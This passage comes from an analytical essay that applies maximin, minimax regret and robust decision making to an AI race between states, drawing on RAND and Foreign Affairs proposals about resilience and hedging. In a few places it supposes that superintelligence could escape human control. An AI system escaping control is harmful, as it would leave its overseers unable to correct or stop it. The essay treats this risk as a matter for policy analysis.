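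Harsanyi also argues that maximin is reasonable only where its recommendations match, or nearly match, those of expected value. The case of a reliable agreement supports him. Maximin recommends that the security-seeker keep the agreement. Expected value recommends the same unless the security-seeker's chance of dominance is more than ten times the chance of catastrophe. Sunstein accepts the related criticism that maximin risks being trivial when all of Rawls's conditions hold, because no special theory is needed to justify avoiding a disaster when it means giving up almost nothing.

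### Why a race is not a zero-sum game

Maximin has a much stronger justification in *zero-sum games*, where whatever one player gains the other loses. In 1928 von Neumann proved that every such game with two players and a finite number of options has a value, *v*. One player can guarantee an average of at least *v*, and the other can keep the first player's average from exceeding *v*. They may have to choose at random to do this. For example, if one player wins a dollar from the other when two coins match and loses a dollar when they differ, each can guarantee breaking even on average by tossing their coin.

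Assuming the worst is sensible in such a game because the opponent can do well only by making the player do badly. This reason doesn't extend to decisions in general. Someone deciding whether to fly to Chicago, for example, doesn't face an opponent who is trying to crash the plane. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* mocks the popular belief that someone had "proved by game theory" that maximin was the best strategy for living prudently.

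A race with a shared danger of catastrophe is not zero-sum, because both states prefer balance to catastrophe. Changing the units or zero points of their values cannot remove that common interest. In the running example, two security-seekers get a total of 100 points if both hold back, 64 if one races and 52 if both race.

The race would be zero-sum if each state cared only about the gap between itself and its rival. For two security-seekers, a state that races alone comes out 27 points ahead, and the gap is zero if both do the same thing. Each should then race, and von Neumann's theorem would support that choice. But a state with these values would consider catastrophe as good as balance, because neither leaves a gap. Even a government that hated coming second would be unlikely to rate the two equally.

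Expecting the worst from a rival can therefore mean expecting it to act against its own interests. A state that seeks security has no reason to race against a rival that holds back, but if two such states each prepare for the other to race, both will race.

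## Can a state choose well without agreed probabilities?

Maximin needs no probabilities, but it ranks acts only by their worst outcomes, regardless of whether another act would have done better. In 1951 Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic", as *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) recounts, and suggested minimax regret instead. That rule selects the act whose largest possible regret, meaning its shortfall from the best available choice, is smallest.

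The security-seeking state does best by matching its rival's choice, so it has regret only when their choices differ. Its regret is 4.5 points if it races and the rival holds back, and 7.5 points if it holds back and the rival races. Racing has the smaller maximum regret, so under the minimax regret rule, the state should race.

With only two acts and two cases, minimax regret always gives the same answer as expected value at even odds. A government that uses it here is therefore choosing as if its rival were equally likely to race or hold back.

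In the last section's example with two advisers, a state using maximin would race, but one using minimax regret would hold back. Holding back can leave the state at most 7.5 points worse off than the better choice, while racing can leave it 28.6 points worse off.

The economist Charles Manski has long argued for using minimax regret in public policy. In an example from *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024), a planner knows how well people do under an existing policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, but knows nothing about a proposed replacement except how each person would vote. A planner using maximin always keeps the old policy, even if 95 per cent prefer the new one, because those voters might gain almost nothing and the other 5 per cent might lose everything. A planner using minimax regret also considers the gains people might miss under the old policy,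 and adopts the new one if the share of people who prefer it is greater than the average welfare under the old one. If that average is 0.6, a 70 per cent vote is enough.

### Adding a hedge

Governments usually have more than two options. Suppose the security-seeker could also hedge by keeping a general lead in AI and making itself more resilient, without racing to superintelligence. Suppose hedging is worth 48 if the rival holds back and 23 if it races. These invented figures are slightly better than the 47.75 and 22.25 from an even mix of racing and holding back.

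| Option | Rival holds back | Rival races | Largest regret | Worst result | Expected value if restraint is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 45.5 | 26 | 4.5 | **26** | 41.6 |
| Hold back | 50 | 18.5 | 7.5 | 18.5 | **43.7** |
| Hedge | 48 | 23 | **3** | 23 | 43.0 |

Each rule now picks a different option. Minimax regret picks the hedge, maximin picks racing, and expected value picks holding back.

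The hedge is most useful when advisers cannot agree. Suppose one thinks the rival has a 50 per cent chance of holding back and another thinks it has an 80 per cent chance. Racing is best on the first adviser's estimate, and holding back would be 1.5 points worse. Holding back is best on the second's, and racing would be 2.1 points worse. The hedge is only 0.25 points worse than the best option on the first estimate and 0.7 points worse on the second, so both advisers could accept it without settling their argument. If they agreed on a probability between 55 and 69 per cent, the hedge would also have the highest expected value.

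*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) explains that when a planner can mix two options, the minimax-regret choice is always a mix. In the original example, a state that raced with a probability of 62.5 per cent would have an average regret of 2.8 whatever its rival did, compared with 3 for the hedge. A health service can do something similar by giving a new treatment to only some of its patients. A country cannot split its future between two options in this way, and few citizens would accept a lottery to choose between them.

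### An option that changes the answer

Now remove the hedge and add a reckless option, worth 56 if the rival holds back and −50 if it races. (These figures fall outside the range of the security-seeker's four outcomes, but an option worth 54 and 0 would have the same effect.)

| Option | Regret if the rival holds back | Regret if the rival races | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10.5 | 0 | 10.5 |
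| Hold back | 6 | 7.5 | **7.5** |
| Reckless option | 0 | 76 | 76 |

Under the rule, the state should now hold back, although the payoffs from racing and holding back have not changed. The reckless option has by far the largest regret, and even a government that maximised expected value would choose it only if it were more than 92 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. Adding this option still changes the choice between the other two, because regret is measured against the best available payoff, and the reckless option raises that payoff in the case where the rival holds back.

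The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954, arguing that an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others. Maximin does not have this flaw. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) notes that adding or removing options never changes how maximin ranks the rest.

Manski replies in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that this is not a sound reason to dismiss the rule. An act with a small maximum regret is close to the best available act in every case, which is a valuable guarantee for someone who cannot say which case is real. The guarantee has to depend on which acts are available, because an act that was nearly the best no longer is if a new option could have brought a much better result.

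Defenders also point out that most bad options have no such effect. The economist Jörg Stoye based the rule on a weaker condition, which *Maximin Safety* (2015) and *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) discuss. Under this condition, adding an option can change the choice among the others only if the new option is strictly the best in at least one case. The reckless option changes the choice only because it is best when the rival holds back. If it were worth 49 in that case instead of 56, the state would still race.

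This is a fair defence when everyone agrees on the list of options, but governments often don't. Suppose the government in the hedge example rules out holding back as politically impossible. The best result against a restrained rival is now 48, so the largest regret from racing falls to 2.5, while the hedge's is still 3. Removing restraint from the list therefore makes the rule switch from the hedge, which was the compromise, to racing.

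Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, warn that officials could exploit this feature to get the result they want. They also find that minimax rules depend heavily on which scenarios a planner considers, so the planner may only be replacing arbitrary probabilities with a few arbitrarily chosen scenarios. Before relying on minimax regret, a government should therefore check whether the advice stays the same under reasonable changes to both lists.

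### Testing strategies against many futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method called robust decision making, which includes this kind of check. Analysts use a computer model to test a few strategies in hundreds or thousands of futures, each combining the uncertain facts differently. They score the results, often by regret, and look for conditions shared by the futures in which a strategy fails. They then revise the strategy to cope with those futures and test it again. They consider probabilities at the end, when they ask how likely the bad futures would have to be for a different strategy to be better.

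The running example can be used for a very small version, in which the danger of racing is half, the same as or double the original figures. The other outcomes keep their proportions to one another, and the hedge keeps its slight advantage over an even mix. The table shows the security-seeker's regret in six futures.

| Danger of racing | What the rival does | Race | Hold back | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
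| Half | Holds back | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | Races | 0 | 9.1 | 3.8 |
| Same | Holds back | 4.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Same | Races | 0 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Double | Holds back | 12.5 | 0 | 6 |
| Double | Races | 0 | 4.3 | 1.4 |

Suppose the government counts a regret above 5 as a failure. Holding back fails in two futures, both with a racing rival. Racing and the hedge fail only in the future where the rival is restrained and the danger is double, though the hedge's regret exceeds 5 by much less.

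To avoid that failure, the state could begin with the hedge and plan to hold back if research showed that racing was twice as dangerous as it had thought. If it could switch in time, its largest regret would fall from 6 to 4.3, and the strategy would not fail in any of the six futures.

Robust decision making cannot make up for a poor model, and there are no past races to superintelligence to check a model against. If every future in the test leaves out something important, a strategy can do well in all of them and still be bad.

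### Riding out the arrival of AGI

Some recent American proposals follow the same reasoning without the arithmetic. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) think the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes. They want it to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter its adversaries' new military uses of AI. They say the strategy is not meant to win the race or to slow it down.

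They borrow the name from nuclear strategy, in which a country able to "ride out" an attack did not have to respond at once. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview, Mueller recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union feared a surprise attack in the 1950s. By the late 1960s each had weapons that could survive one, so neither had to act as quickly in a crisis. The two researchers hope that resilience will give governments similar confidence about AI. They compare the coming years to "shooting the rapids", where staying afloat matters more than in a regatta.

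The strategy covers a wide range of futures. It does not depend on a precise definition of AGI, on the United States reaching AGI first, or on whether the first country to reach it gains a lasting advantage. It would be most useful if progress were uneven and the transition long, which Frelinger and Mueller think is more likely than many people suppose.

The resilience strategy deals less well with a sudden intelligence explosion. An anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), objects that resilience may not keep a country competitive if its rival's AI improves itself very quickly. The Cold War is no guide here, because nuclear weapons did not build better nuclear weapons. The strategy also does little about loss of control. Frelinger and Mueller are mainly concerned with conflict between states, but even if a country is well prepared for a Chinese attack, its own companies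 can still build an AI system they cannot control.

Frelinger and Mueller assume that governments can do little to influence the pace of AI, which largely removes the choice between racing and holding back. But resilience can affect that choice. In the running example, suppose it turned half of all cases of subordination into balance. Against a racing rival, holding back would then be worth 30.5 instead of 18.5, and racing would be worth 34 instead of 26. Holding back gains more because subordination is the greater danger for a state that has fallen behind. The largest regret from holding back falls to 3.5, below the 4.5 for racing, so a state using minimax regret would now hold back even without the hedge. Resilience could therefore make it safe enough to hold back, though Frelinger and Mueller do not propose it for that purpose.

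Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes an economic argument for resilience. Jackson expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life, as the sociologist Charles Perrow argued accidents are in other complex systems. A country's net gain from AI is then its benefits minus its losses from accidents. A country that came second but had fewer and less damaging accidents could overtake the winner over the following years. Jackson tests the idea on four imagined futures between abundance and ruin, and finds that resilience matters more as accidents become more serious and spread more easily. If one country's lead became permanent dominance, though, the others would have no chance to catch up later.

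### Eight possible worlds

In January 2026 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government, published *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs* about planning for several futures at once. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals will find it easy or hard to copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. The possible answers combine into eight worlds.

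| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | Main advice for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project; tighten export controls as far as possible |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Develop AI at a measured pace and protect the lead |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Racing | Race "defensively", adding new protections with each advance |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build defences, or perhaps hold back |
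| 5 | No | Hard | Racing | Invest steadily in research and industry; spread American systems early |
| 6 | No | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and broad prosperity |
| 7 | No | Easy | Racing | Match China's pace and compete to supply other countries |
| 8 | No | Easy | Not racing | Let expected revenue guide investment; compete on adoption |

A crash programme might be warranted only in the first world. Even there, Sullivan and Feldman consider an agreement with China to limit development while safety catches up, though they expect it to be fragile. In the second world, they think the United States could reasonably slow down on its own for the sake of safety.

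They recommend that the government choose the world it thinks most likely as its base case and test each policy against that case. It should then look for ways to soften the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, even if those worlds are less likely, and ask which policies it could reverse. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that the base case was wrong. Some investments, including those in computing power, energy, advanced manufacturing, basic research and alliances, look useful in most of the worlds.

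This still relies on probabilities. Two officials who disagree about whether superintelligence is possible will choose different base cases, and the essay doesn't calculate how much each could lose by being wrong, as robust decision making would.

The more serious omission is the danger of superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman discuss loss of control as a risk to manage within each world, and suggest that whether superintelligence is "beneficial" or "dangerous" could become a further question once it is within reach. That is late to ask, because the danger affects whether a state should race. In the small test above, doubling the danger nearly tripled the regret from racing against a restrained rival. If superintelligence would probably escape control, a Manhattan Project might be the worst available policy in World One.

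Other RAND researchers also advise against committing to a single forecast. In *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, a December 2026 RAND presentation, Matt Chessen describes seven typical strategies, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and argues that each depends on unsettled assumptions. He warns that committing too late closes off options just as committing too early does. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compare six strategies and recommend starting with "no-regret steps". Strictly, such a step would have to be the best choice in every case, and few policies meet that standard because money and engineers used for one precaution are not available for another.

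### Would a rival recognise a hedge?

A government can hedge only if it can stop its companies from racing. Sullivan and Feldman note that many leading American laboratories are betting on superintelligence. If the government invested in resilience while those laboratories rushed ahead, it would be racing in practice. Sullivan and Feldman think the government has considerable indirect influence through export controls, permits, purchases and the expectations it creates among investors. That influence has mostly encouraged speed so far.

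China would also have to recognise the policy as a hedge. Jim Mitre of RAND warned in *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) that an American Manhattan Project might provoke China to race, while a moratorium might let it get ahead. A hedge is supposed to avoid both dangers, but much of it would look like preparation for a race, because data centres, power stations and chip factories are useful both for a general lead and for a dash to superintelligence. The anonymous review of AGI Rideout suggests that Beijing could see even defensive measures as preparation for a breakout.

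The regret figures so far assume that the rival's choice doesn't depend on the state's. The security-seeker may also consider a rival that copies it. If the state races, the rival races too, and the state gets 26 instead of the 50 it would have got by holding back. If the state hedges, its result depends on how the rival interprets the hedge.

| Option | Rival always holds back | Rival always races | Rival copies the state | Largest regret |
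|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 4.5 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Hold back | 0 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Hedge, if the rival sees restraint | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Hedge, if the rival sees racing | 2 | 3 | 27 | 27 |

If a rival copies what it thinks the state is doing, the hedge has the smallest maximum regret when the rival sees it as restraint. It has the largest when the rival mistakes it for racing, because the state then provokes a race without trying to win it. When the only options are racing and holding back, adding this rival also changes the minimax-regret choice to holding back.

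The hedge can lose its advantage even if it alarms the rival only slightly. Suppose the rival has a 50 per cent chance of holding back if the state does. Holding back is then worth 34.25, and the hedge is worth more only if it leaves the rival's chance of holding back above 45 per cent.

A state could make its hedge easier to recognise by starting with the measures least useful for an attack. Protecting hospitals and power grids from AI-enabled sabotage doesn't threaten other states. Securing AI models against theft is riskier, because a rival that can't steal them could lose hope of catching up, which would give it more reason to strike. Resilience would also look less threatening if the state made the promises not to attack that Mazarr proposes.

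States need some way to check promises to hold back. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that first decide how closely to oversee their own AI industries, then choose in each period whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that cannot see what its own companies are doing cannot prove to others that it is holding back. The researchers therefore recommend registers of computing power, licences, audits, incident reports and inspection methods that do not expose secrets.

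The same measures would help a state show that it was hedging and not secretly racing. They take time to build, and in this model too, cheating becomes harder to deter as AGI gets closer. A government that wants a credible hedge would therefore have to start overseeing its own laboratories well before it knew which future it was in.
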